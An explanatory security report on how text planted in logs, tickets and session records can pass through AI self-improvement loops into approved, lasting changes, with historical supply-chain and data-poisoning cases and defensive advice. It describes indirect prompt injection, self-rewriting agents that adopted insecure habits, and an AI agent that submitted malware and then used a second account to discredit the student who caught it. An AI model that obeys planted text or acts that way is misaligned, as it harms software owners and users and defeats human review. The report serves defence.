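# Injected text that becomes an approved system change: how the compromise persists and how to prevent, detect and remove it

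## How an improvement loop works and where planted text can enter

In an improvement loop, AI agents read records of how a piece of software behaved and propose changes to that software. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, run commands and edit code. The records, called telemetry, include logs, metrics, error reports and transcripts of users' sessions. A proposed change is usually a pull request, the standard way to offer an edit to a shared code base. A person or an automated check then accepts or rejects the change at a step called the approval gate.

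Several companies publicly described such loops in 2026. These loops are attractive because they can run overnight, finding and repairing faults that no engineer had time to look at. They are also a security risk because much of what they read is text from customers, website visitors or strangers on a public bug tracker, and one of those people may want the software to change in a way its owner would never choose. If the loop turns that person's text into a change and someone approves it, the harmful change becomes part of the product.

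### From a frustrated user to a merged fix

Factory's *Signals* (2026) describes a system that finds where customers struggle with the company's coding agents, called Droids. Once a day, the system collects the sessions from the past twenty-four hours, drops those with fewer than thirty agent steps, and sends the rest to a language model. The model looks for what Factory calls friction: tool failures, a user rephrasing the same request three times in a row, or a user rejecting an action the agent proposed. It rates the severity of each instance and describes it in abstract terms instead of quoting the user. A sample daily report from January 2026 covers 1,946 sessions. The system also compares error logs from Factory's own servers with friction from the same hours, so it can link a rise in rephrasing to, for example, timeouts in one internal service.

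When a pattern crosses a threshold, Signals files a ticket in the company's issue tracker. A Droid assigns itself the ticket, writes a fix, opens a pull request and reviews its own work. A human then approves the merge, which is the loop's one human approval step. Factory reports that 73% of issues are "auto-resolved" and that the loop takes under four hours on average to produce a fix. It does not define "auto-resolved" or give the number of issues, so the figures are better evidence of the loop's speed than of the quality of its fixes.

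Nobody at Factory reads the conversations. The company presents this as a privacy measure, and it is a sensible one, but it weakens security because the approver works from a fix and a ticket, both at some distance from anything a user typed. The threshold reduces this risk, since a single odd session should not be enough to produce a ticket. The human step may also shrink. Factory wrote in January that it was adding automation every month. *Recursively Self-Improving Agents as Autonomous Software Engineering*, a later talk abstract by Factory engineer Singhal (2026), lists reducing the burden of human review among the design questions.

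PostHog, whose tools record how people use a website or app, offers its customers a loop of this kind, described in *The self-improving loop*. Built-in pipelines monitor error tracking, recordings of visitors' sessions, support tickets and public issue trackers, while scheduled agents called scouts explore the data more freely. Each finding becomes a signal. The loop groups signals that seem to concern the same problem into a report, and an agent investigates the report against the customer's data and code. If the agent judges that a concrete change would help, and the customer has turned on pull requests (they are off by default), another agent builds the change in a sandbox and opens a pull request, which a person must merge before the change reaches production. Otherwise, the report waits in an inbox for a person's input.

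PostHog's *Anatomy of a pull request* gives a composite example. After a new release, error tracking catches an exception in the checkout code, session recordings show users clicking a button repeatedly and leaving, and two customers write to support that they cannot complete an order. The loop groups this evidence together. The investigating agent finds that a discount function returns nothing for an old type of coupon, and the implementing agent adds the missing check and a test. It then describes the problem, suggests reviewers based on the code's history and keeps working until the automated tests pass. The fix is merged about a day after the first exception.

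The customers' words have been rewritten several times by the time the engineer reads that description. AI Engineer's *Self-Driving Products* (2026), a write-up and transcript of a talk by the PostHog engineer Joshua Snyder, explains why some of this rewriting is done. The team first grouped signals by the similarity of their raw text, which put all the errors in one group and all the chat messages in another. Grouping improved once a language model wrote a statement of what each signal was about and the system compared those statements instead. A loop that reads many kinds of record would be hard to build without this step.

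Such loops still handle a modest share of work. In *10,000 PRs a month is easy*, PostHog says its self-driving loop opens around 4% of pull requests in its main repository, while agents of all kinds open about 70%. But approval can be close to routine. According to PostHog, one customer, the health assistant Juno, merges roughly 90% of the pull requests it gets this way. The merge rate alone doesn't show whether that reflects good fixes or light review.

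### When the loop edits the agent's own instructions

An improvement loop can change an agent's instructions as well as product code. Warp, which makes an AI-powered terminal for developers, runs loops that edit skills, which are stored instructions that an agent consults in later tasks. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes a pair of skills. A base skill tells an agent how to do a job, such as sorting new issues on GitHub, where Warp hosts its public code. An improver skill runs on a schedule, collects the feedback people left on the agent's work, and proposes a small edit to the base skill.

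In Segner's example, the sorting agent failed to apply a label, and a Warp maintainer commented on the issue to say which label it needed and why. The improver agent later pulled recent issues with feedback, summarised them into a file, read the file back and opened a pull request against the base skill. Once a person merges such an edit, every later run of the sorting agent follows it. Warp's *What Goes Into a Self-Improvement Loop for a Software Factory?* describes another source of feedback that its loops can learn from, scorers, which grade the full transcript of a finished run.

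Warp's team tells others to assume that feedback will sometimes be wrong, to filter whose input counts, and to keep a human in at least one of two steps, the filtering or the final review. Warp's filter depends on knowing who wrote a comment, whereas PostHog tries to recognise malicious messages as they arrive. Snyder acknowledged that some of PostHog's sources are public, so anyone who visits a customer's website can trigger an error containing text meant for the agent downstream. He described a language model at the top of the pipeline that checks each signal for malicious intent and drops the ones it judges unsafe.

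### Why a model may obey what it was only meant to read

Snyder's example is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an AI model will read and the model treats them as orders. The attacker needs no access to the AI system, only to something the system will process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve it.

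In SQL injection, an older attack than prompt injection, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database engine never interprets the entry as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent protection. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every file or web page as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and predicts the next token. It has learned to distinguish instructions from data, but does so with varying reliability. David C concludes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should design for the risk that remains.

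Developers label the parts of the sequence to show which text came from the user and which from a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how those labels affect the model's internal activations. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations, wrapping identical web text in different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers assigned an 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when all labels were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's text. TheAI model was therefore identifying reasoning by its style and hardly using the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate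 rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Most injection attempts in a public competition failed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models resist injection better. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones, though it still had some success against every model it trained against. Even a low success rate is a greater risk in an improvement loop than in a chat window, because the loop reads thousands of records a day and an outsider can keep adding to them.

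### Six links from planted text to lasting change

An ordinary injection influences an agent for only one session. For example, the agent might read a poisoned page and send a private file to a stranger. The damage may be serious and irreversible, but the influence ends with the session because the next one starts without the page in context. In an improvement loop, the influence can continue after the text is gone if six things happen in order.

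1. **Planted.** An outsider writes text into a record that the loop will read, for instance a support ticket or an error report.
2. **Read.** An agent takes that record in as part of its work.
3. **Restated.** An agent summarises the text, groups it with other findings or writes it up as a ticket. If its origin drops away in the process, so that it seems to come from a trusted source, the rewriting amounts to laundering.
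4. **Proposed.** An agent turns the restated text into an edit to code, configuration, prompts or skills.
5. **Approved.** A person or an automated check accepts the edit.
6. **Kept.** The edit stays in the system and shapes what it does from then on, even if someone later deletes the original text.

The sixth link is persistence, where the effect of a sentence depends on where the agent stores it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, gives the example of an innocent-looking remark that a certain user prefers the fastest option even at a higher price. On a web page, the remark is a stranger's claim. In long-term memory it is a preference, in a skill it is a decision rule, and in a workflow policy it can steer many later tasks. Its authority grows even though the wording stays the same. Approval gives planted text especially strong authority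 because it adds the owner's consent.

The planted text doesn't need to contain an instruction. Snyder remarked that an agent given a vague problem will try to fix something, and a false but believable report of a fault might start the same process. A filter that looks for malicious instructions, like the one at the start of PostHog's pipeline, might not flag it.

Once a text has been planted, its chance of causing a lasting change is the product of five conditional chances, one for each remaining link, given that the earlier ones held. Five even chances multiply to about 3%. Because the chances multiply, a defender can greatly reduce the risk by making any one link unlikely. Nobody can yet put real numbers into the product, because researchers have mostly studied the links separately, on different systems, and a text that gets past one link may be the wrong sort for the next. Chen and colleagues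 reach a similar view of the wider field, where studies of memory, tools and runtime controls supply "different segments of an evidence chain."

### How much of the chain anyone has shown

As of early December 2026, no public case shows all six links with a real person at the approval gate. The nearest is a laboratory study, *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026), of research agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own harness, the code, prompts, tools and settings around a model that make it work as an agent. The attacker controlled only the practice tasks the agents used to measure themselves. Those tasks rewarded code that doesn't check a website's security certificate, which lets someone on the network impersonate the site.

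Two of the three systems, which the researchers left essentially unmodified, wrote the habit into their own instructions. In all five poisoned runs of those two, the resulting agent produced insecure code in 30 out of 30 attempts at ordinary tasks that gave no reason for it. Agents that had evolved on clean tasks never did. One system had a committee of three AI reviewers, which let the change through. The habit also survived further rounds of self-improvement on clean tasks. The third system's instructions discouraged task-specific fixes, and the attack worked there only after Roesner and Kohno changed those instructions. Poisoned input therefore led to a lasting change, but the input was a set of tests rather than a user's records, and no human reviewed anything.

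On a deployed product, the evidence extends only to the fourth link, the proposed change. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) showed that a planted public issue could lead GitHub's coding agent to open a harmful pull request on the security firm's own demonstration project. The firm assumed the maintainer's approval and did not test it.

In July 2026, an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing submitted a pull request containing malware to a real open-source project, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Planted text had no part in it. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and warned the project's maintainer. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit him. Human review worked in this case, with help from someone who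 was not the approver.

The lack of a documented attack that passed human approval is weak evidence that such attacks are difficult. Snyder was still calling PostHog's pipeline an alpha version in his 2026 talk, so attackers have had little time and few targets. A successful attack would also be easy to miss because, like a legitimate change, it would leave a merged pull request with passing tests, a sensible description and a reviewer's name.

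## Earlier cases of poisoned data and compromised software supply chains

Improvement loops are too new to have much of a record of attacks, but the software they edit has a long one. For decades, attackers have got harmful changes into trusted programs through supply-chain attacks, which corrupt something the victim depends on, such as a compiler, build server, shared library or update. Data poisoning is the counterpart in machine learning, where the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. In both, the harm reaches the victim through an ordinary process that usually works.

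The older cases are useful mainly as evidence about who gave approval, what that person was looking at, and how anyone eventually noticed the compromise. They are weak evidence about how likely an attack on a loop is.

### Clean source, harmful program

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the Turing Award lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, described a way to hide a harmful change from anyone who reads the code. His example was the C compiler. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the binary file that a computer runs. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so they need the old compiler to build the new one.

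Thompson first altered the compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and compiled it into a version that accepted a password of Thompson's choosing as well as the real one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have become suspicious, so a second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations into the compiled result. After building and installing that compiler once, Thompson could delete both alterations from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the installed compiler produced another harmful compiler.

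Thompson confirmed that he had carried out the attack internally, according to *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi. Someone in another department noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. That person's group rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a lower-level language, and unintentionally broke the chain of compromised compilers. According to course notes from NYU, Thompson's version never spread widely, but a worm found in 2009 did much the same to the compiler for Delphi, another programming language.

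*Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier, 2006) describes a defence by David A. Wheeler called diverse double-compiling. Programmers had long assumed there was no defence. The defender builds the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to build the same source again. If the final binary matches the suspect one bit for bit, the suspect contains nothing that its source doesn't, provided the second compiler doesn't carry the same trick.

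A loop that edits its own harness is circular in the same way, since the current agent writes part of the next one. The insecure habit in Roesner and Kohno's study, whose title borrows Thompson's, persisted this way. But the habit was easier for a defender to find than Thompson's alteration, because it was in written instructions, where a person could have found it, rather than in a binary that nobody reads.

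SolarWinds, which sells network-management software, suffered a less circular version of the problem in 2020. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the company's network and put a program on the server that built its Orion product. According to CrowdStrike's January 2021 analysis, the program, which the security firm called SUNSPOT, waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with a doctored version and restored the original afterwards, so a developer reading the stored source would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the finished update with its own certificate, and customers' computers accepted it because the signature was genuine.

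The first harmful updates went out in March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers received one. The attackers then broke into a much smaller number, including several US government agencies. FireEye, a security company that was one of the victims, discovered the compromise that December. It was investigating a theft of its own tools after an alert about an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account, and it traced the intrusion back to Orion. The update carried SolarWinds' signature, which showed that it came from the company but not that it matched the code the company's developers had written.

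### Testing the reviewers of the Linux kernel

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, email their patches to maintainers, who decide which to accept. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, studied whether these human reviewers would catch a small fix that was deliberately wrong.

*Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020) describes three patches for the Linux kernel, each under five lines long, that fixed real but minor bugs. Each patch also supplied the one condition still needed to turn a dormant weakness elsewhere in the kernel into a real vulnerability. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would immediately reveal the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and send a correct fix. They reported that this procedure kept all three flawed patches out of Linux. Their paper, *On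 the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, was due to appear at a leading security conference in 2021.

A later examination by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board gave a different picture from that account, which suggests that reviewers were ready to accept the flaws. According to a summary by the news site LWN, which destinyland reproduced in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, five patches came from two false identities. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account. Another was valid because its intended bug didn't work. The other three contained real bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because they had noticed the bug.

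The Linux review board decided that review had worked and found that invalid patches "were caught, or ignored" (Sharma, 2021, *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*). But a reviewer who ignores a patch, or rejects it for some other fault, might have approved a tidier version with the same flaw. Three patches are also too few to estimate how often reviewers catch deliberately harmful ones.

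In the comments under *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021), a developer posting as wtarreau explained why such patches are hard to review. Each one made a good case that a potential problem existed. To check whether the problem was real, a reviewer would have to repeat the contributor's supposed analysis, and a project that required this for every patch would make very little progress. The approver in an improvement loop has the same difficulty, because an agent that investigates a fault and writes the fix also writes a persuasive explanation, and the agent is used because nobody had time to investigate.

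The study's ethics caused a longer argument than its results. In a letter to the conference chairs, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other signatories objected that the researchers had experimented on the kernel's developers with no sign of prior approval from an ethics board. Wu and Lu answered that they had studied a process and collected no personal information. They had not applied to their university's board at first because they did not think of the work as human research, and the board later ruled it exempt. They apologised for wasting maintainers' time but said they had not found a better way to do the study.

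The quarrel began on Twitter in November 2020 and resumed in April 2021, when another Minnesota researcher sent a bad patch. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, assumed it was part of the same experiment. Edge reports that he told maintainers to reject contributions from the university by default and prepared to undo 190 earlier ones, with another 68 needing a closer look. The researcher had in fact sent the new patch in good faith, using a poor bug-finding tool. In *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, a message to other kernel developers, Machek (2021) asked whether the community now owed the university an apology too.

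Commenters under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) disagreed about what kind of wrong the University of Minnesota study was. René Mayrhofer, who signed the letter, argued that any harm without consent is unethical, including wasted time, and that a deceptive study needs oversight from an independent committee. Another commenter thought that comparing a bad patch to medical experiments on unwilling patients trivialised the medical cases. Few defended the researchers' methods. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the study "ill-conceived", and the researchers withdrew the paper.

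Mayrhofer's objection concerns consent and oversight. A company testing its own approval gate can meet it far more easily than Wu and Lu could, because management can authorise the exercise and tell staff in advance that such tests happen, as many workplaces already do with fake phishing emails.

The affair also showed how much work doubt about past contributions can create. None of the three harmful patches had got into the kernel, yet the board's report thanked developers for re-reading the university's past work, and a commenter counted 85 of them. Most of the suspect patches turned out to be acceptable. By the end of April 2021, LWN's editor counted 42 that the kernel developers still meant to remove.

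### Two years of good work on XZ Utils

The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor gained the authority to approve changes instead of trying to slip them past someone else. XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, used it. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it since 2009.

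Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, reconstructed the attack from the project's code history, GitHub records and 307 mailing-list messages. Someone using the name Jia Tan proposed a first patch in October 2021 and soon began reviewing other people's code, handling even fairly complicated changes reasonably well. In May and June 2022, accounts that the researchers think were probably sock puppets pressed Collin on the mailing list to add maintainers. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) treats that pressure as a distinct stage of the attack, in which control passed gradually from Collin to Jia Tan.

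By the end of 2022 Jia Tan had permission to change the code directly. In December Jia Tan created the project's new home on GitHub, which Jia Tan then owned, and published a release. Most of Jia Tan's contributions over the years were documentation and translations, which take little expertise and draw little scrutiny. Only eight commits (recorded changes to the code) contained anything malicious.

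Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained the backdoor. It was meant to let anyone with a particular private key into servers that accept remote logins through SSH, the standard tool for controlling a computer from a distance. The attacker had stored the harmful code in files that looked like test data, which compression projects ordinarily contain. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, pointed out that the part that activated this code was not in the public repository, only in the release archives, the packaged copies that Linux distributions download. Collin's statement, which Solar Designer (2024) reposted in the same email thread, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed those archives.

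Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins had slowed from about 0.3 seconds to 0.8. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how a program uses memory. Jia Tan had noticed those errors too, and version 5.6.1, released on 9 March, contained supposed fixes for them. Freund identified the backdoor on 28 March, 33 days after the first harmful release, and published his finding the next day. By then, distributions had put the bad versions mostly into their test releases, and Przymus and Durieux knew of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

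Collin then had to go back through almost three years of commits. He also undid some harmless ones because this made the code easier to maintain. In hindsight, Przymus and Durieux found oddities in Jia Tan's conduct, such as the amount of time invested, but they concluded that enthusiastic volunteers often look the same. It would be hard to name a moment when Collin, who was short of help and receiving good work, should have refused it.

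### Changes that skipped the reviewer

In the Amazon Q incident, the change bypassed the existing approval gate. Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers add to the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) as an extension. It had more than 964,000 installs, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Someone told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request to the extension's public repository on 13 July 2025 and received "admin credentials on a silver platter" in return.

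AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, reported in its security bulletin that the intruder had used an access token to commit code to the repository, and that the release process had automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. The code was a prompt, written in ordinary language, that instructed the assistant to destroy the user's data and cloud resources. Version 1.84.0 went out on 17 July. mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), an archived news report, attributes the access to a misconfigured workflow or loose permissions, and says that Amazon did not know about the compromise until security researchers contacted it on 23 July. Amazon released a clean version the next day.

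AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so no customer lost anything. The error was a lucky accident, or possibly deliberate, and Amazon's controls played no part in preventing harm. For a week, nearly a million installations could have updated to a version that no one at Amazon had knowingly approved.

The Miasma worm, which spread through public code repositories in 2026, exploited files that reviewers tend to skip. *Config Files That Run Code*, an analysis by SafeDep, which sells supply-chain security tools, describes configuration files for seven programs, including the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI and the editors Cursor and VS Code. These files look like settings but can contain a command. Some programs run the command when a developer opens the folder or starts an agent session, usually after a one-time prompt asking whether to trust the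 folder.

SafeDep's main example is a commit to a public project. It used the name of GitHub's automation account, had a title describing a routine dependency update, and was marked to skip the project's automated checks. It added six files. Five existed only to start the sixth, which searched for passwords and access keys for cloud services and code repositories and sent them to the attacker. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories.

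Two approvals failed because the disguise made the commit look like routine automated work, which few people read, and developers then clicked through the trust prompt. The worm persisted because its files stay in the repository after the first infection and can run again for each new person who opens the project. Improvement loops produce a steady flow of machine-written commits, some of which edit exactly this kind of file, so a similar disguise would be easy to miss there.

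### From poisoned datasets to 250 documents

An attacker can poison training data after its curators have checked it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined large public training datasets. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses. The curators check the pages when they compile the list, and each later user downloads whatever the addresses then hold. Some of the domains had expired after the lists were compiled, so anyone could buy them and change the contents. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two well-known datasets.

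The researchers found a related weakness in copies of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text at predictable times, and a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even after an editor corrects the live page. They showed that these attacks were feasible without poisoning anyone's training data. They recommended that curators publish a cryptographic hash of each item, which reveals any later change, and that Wikipedia make the timing of its snapshots harder to predict.

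Most earlier work had expressed the amount of poisoned text needed to compromise a model as a share of its training data, which suggested that larger models, trained on more text, would be harder to poison. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into that text, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared.

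The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data, but the extra clean text hardly weakened the attack.

Producing gibberish in response to a trigger is a narrow behaviour of little use to most attackers. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They also ran smaller experiments on fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adjust a finished model, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The study did not establish whether the pattern continues in much larger models, or whether a similar number of documents in the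 original training could teach something as complicated as writing subtly insecure code. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so the study did not test how hard that would be for an outsider.

The figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to an improvement loop. The loops at Factory, PostHog and Warp give records to an already trained model to read rather than training a model on them, and a single record might be enough to mislead an agent. The study still gives owners reason to doubt that thousands of honest records will dilute a few bad ones, because it found that assumption to be wrong for training.

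### Where the analogy with improvement loops holds and where it breaks

In nearly all of these cases, the approver checked a substitute for what mattered. Thompson's colleagues could read the source code, but they ran the compiled binary. SolarWinds' customers checked a signature, Linux distributions relied on a maintainer's standing, and dataset curators approved a list of addresses. This is also the closest resemblance to an improvement loop, where the person at the end reads a description and an edit and has to take the evidence behind them largely on trust.

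The attacks were also discovered late. People looking into something else found three of them, one through a byte of unexplained growth, one through a half-second delay and one through an unfamiliar phone. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects "were stopped only by luck and manual review." Because the public record leaves out backdoors that nobody has found, it probably makes attackers look clumsier than they are.

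The analogy does not hold for access, because an attacker targeting a loop needs no contributor account, only some way of getting text into a record. Jia Tan spent more than a year earning the right to publish a release, and the intruder at Amazon needed a credential. In *LogJack*, a test of AI agents that debug cloud software, Shah (2026) notes that any ordinary user whose input causes an error can get text into a record, because error messages usually repeat the input. When the agents had permission to fix problems, the share of trials in which they carried out a planted command word for word ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86% for Llama 3.3 70B. These agents acted directly and no one reviewed a proposed change, so the figures cover only the early steps of the attack.

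Authorship also differs from the earlier cases, because the owner's own agent writes the harmful change, which arrives with whatever trust the agent's earlier fixes have earned. Open-source projects rely on contributors putting their reputations at risk, but an outsider who plants text in a log has none at stake. After the Minnesota affair, Kroah-Hartman could search for everything from one university's addresses, and Collin could go through everything by Jia Tan. In a loop, the same search would return every change the agent had made, good and bad. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated contributions to the tool rather than to a person, so that nobody builds up unearned credibility. That would not help here, because the credibility already belongs to the tool.

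Some of the differences favour the defender. Jia Tan wrote the code, saw the errors it caused and adjusted it. Someone who plants text in a support ticket usually can't see the intermediate results, and depends on several agents to pass the idea along and on the last one to turn it into working code. The owner of a loop also controls all of it, and can keep every record, switch off a source or require a second reviewer. Collin could not have asked for any of these in a volunteer project with one maintainer.

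The cases vary most in who, if anyone, approved the change:

| Case | What people trusted | Who approved it | Why approval failed | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler (described 1984) | A compiler whose source looked clean | Anyone who inspected the source | The harm existed only in the binary | A colleague noticed the binary growing | Unknown; a rebuild ended it by accident |
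| SolarWinds (2020) | Signed updates from the vendor | SolarWinds, by signing the build | The attackers swapped a file during the build | FireEye investigated its own break-in | About nine months from the first harmful update |
| "Hypocrite commits" (2020–2021) | Small fixes with a plausible reason | Nobody; maintainers took none of the three flawed patches | It did not fail, though reviewers did not always see the bug | The researchers disclosed the study | The flawed patches never entered the kernel |
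| XZ Utils (2024) | A helpful co-maintainer | Jia Tan, the attacker | The attacker controlled the releases | Freund looked into slow logins | 33 days, after more than two years of preparation |
| Amazon Q Developer (2025) | An official extension | Nobody knowingly; the release was automatic | A misused token bypassed review | Security researchers alerted Amazon | Seven days |
| Miasma (2026) | Configuration files and routine automated commits | Developers, through a one-time trust prompt | Few people read such files or prompts | SafeDep analysed the affected repositories | Unclear; public by early June 2026 |
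| Web-scale datasets (2023) | Lists of web addresses and Wikipedia snapshots | Dataset curators | The contents could change after the check | Researchers demonstrated the weakness | No attack took place |
| 250 documents (2025) | Text collected for training | Nobody; the researchers added the documents | The experiment had no approval step | The researchers measured the effect | Still present when training ended |

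## Listing what the loop reads and who can write to it

An outsider needs only a way to get text into a record, so the owner's first task is to list everything the loop reads and work out who can write to it.

The input inventory lists each source of telemetry. Each entry records who can write to the source, which fields can hold an outsider's text, which agent reads the source and what that agent may do. An outsider is anyone the owner wouldn't let edit the software directly, including paying customers.

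The first item, the server logs, includes text from visitors, because the server copies parts of each request into the log. In an ordinary request log, the server supplies the time, the status code and how long the response took. The visitor supplies the address requested, any search terms and the headers, which are details a browser sends with each request, such as its name and version. Engineers tend to think of a log as something the server writes, so they could easily list this item as "server logs, written by us", which would leave out the text that visitors supply.

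### Following the agents' connections

The agents' own connections are a better starting point than a system diagram, because agents often read more than their owners realise. Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, recommends reviewing every connection to see which tools an agent can use and how an attacker could influence the data those tools return, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*.

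Sentry's debugging agent, Seer, shows how far those connections can extend. Sentry's software collects error reports from other companies' applications. According to Sentry's *Seer*, the agent may examine data including error messages, logs, performance data, source code and traces (records of a request's path through several services). Customers can also connect it to monitoring data in Datadog, Google Cloud and Grafana, to logs in the database service Supabase, and to issues and comments in the issue tracker Linear. An owner who listed only Sentry's error reports would miss everyone who can comment in Linear. Seer's conversational version searches the whole organisation's data and has no finer access controls yet, so the owner can't simply confine it to the safer projects.

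According to a post on Sentry's blog, Seer also uses session replays, which reconstruct what a visitor saw and did on a page. Replays can include whatever the visitor typed. Snyk's *sentry-fix-issues* (2026), a security audit of a skill for fixing faults found through Sentry, rated the skill medium risk partly for this reason.

The owner can check a finished inventory by acting as an ordinary visitor, entering a harmless, unique string wherever the service accepts text, and then searching the agents' inputs for it. If the string appears somewhere the inventory doesn't list, an entry is missing. It also helps to record how long the company keeps each source, because a merged change can easily remain after the record that prompted it is deleted. Datadog, for example, keeps browser sessions and errors for 30 days by default, according to its *Real User Monitoring Data Security*.

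### A worked example

Suppose a small company takes bookings for holiday cottages through its website, where an AI assistant answers guests' questions. Its improvement loop has four agents. An operations agent keeps the servers running, a repair agent fixes bugs, a triage agent sorts support tickets and a review agent looks for ways to improve the assistant. The company's inventory might look like this:

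| Source | Who can write to it | Fields that can hold outsiders' text | Agent that reads it | What that agent may do | First human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request logs | Anyone who can reach the site, including visitors whose requests the firewall blocks | Address requested, search terms, headers | Operations agent | Restart services and change server settings | None |
| Browser error reports | Anyone who copies the reporting key from the site's pages | All fields, including the error message, tags and user details | Repair agent | Read the code and open a pull request | An engineer, before merging |
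| Support tickets | Anyone with an email address | Sender's name, subject, message, attachments | Triage agent | Close tickets and file internal issues | None |
| Session transcripts | Signed-in guests, and the authors of any web page or file the assistant read | Guests' messages, uploaded files, quoted pages | Review agent | Propose edits to the assistant's prompt and skills | The support manager, before merging |
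| Internal issues | Staff and the triage agent | Title and description, if the triage agent drew on a support ticket | Repair agent | Read the code and open a pull request | An engineer, before merging |

The request logs need attention first, because strangers can write to them and the operations agent can act on them without approval. The company could remove that agent's permission to change settings and still use it to diagnose faults. The session transcripts have fewer possible writers, but a bad edit to the assistant's prompt would affect every later conversation.

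The inventory has to include records that agents write for one another, because outsiders can influence them. For example, the triage agent bases its internal issues on support tickets, so a stranger's complaint can reach the repair agent in a form that looks internal. This risk is easy to miss because only staff and the company's own triage agent can write to internal issues, which makes them look like the safest source.

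The company can rely more on a request log than on a browser error report. The server fills in the log's time and status code, so an outsider can't set them directly. A browser error report comes entirely from the visitor's machine, so even the time could be false.

### Reporting keys that anyone can copy

Outsiders can submit browser error reports because the reports come from visitors' own browsers. The browser needs a key to send a report when a page fails, and anyone who opens the page's code can read that key. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* describes the company's version of this key as safe to make public because it lets people submit events but not read anything. It also acknowledges that any user can send an organisation events "with any information they want". Sentry calls such abuse rare and lets customers block addresses or replace the key.

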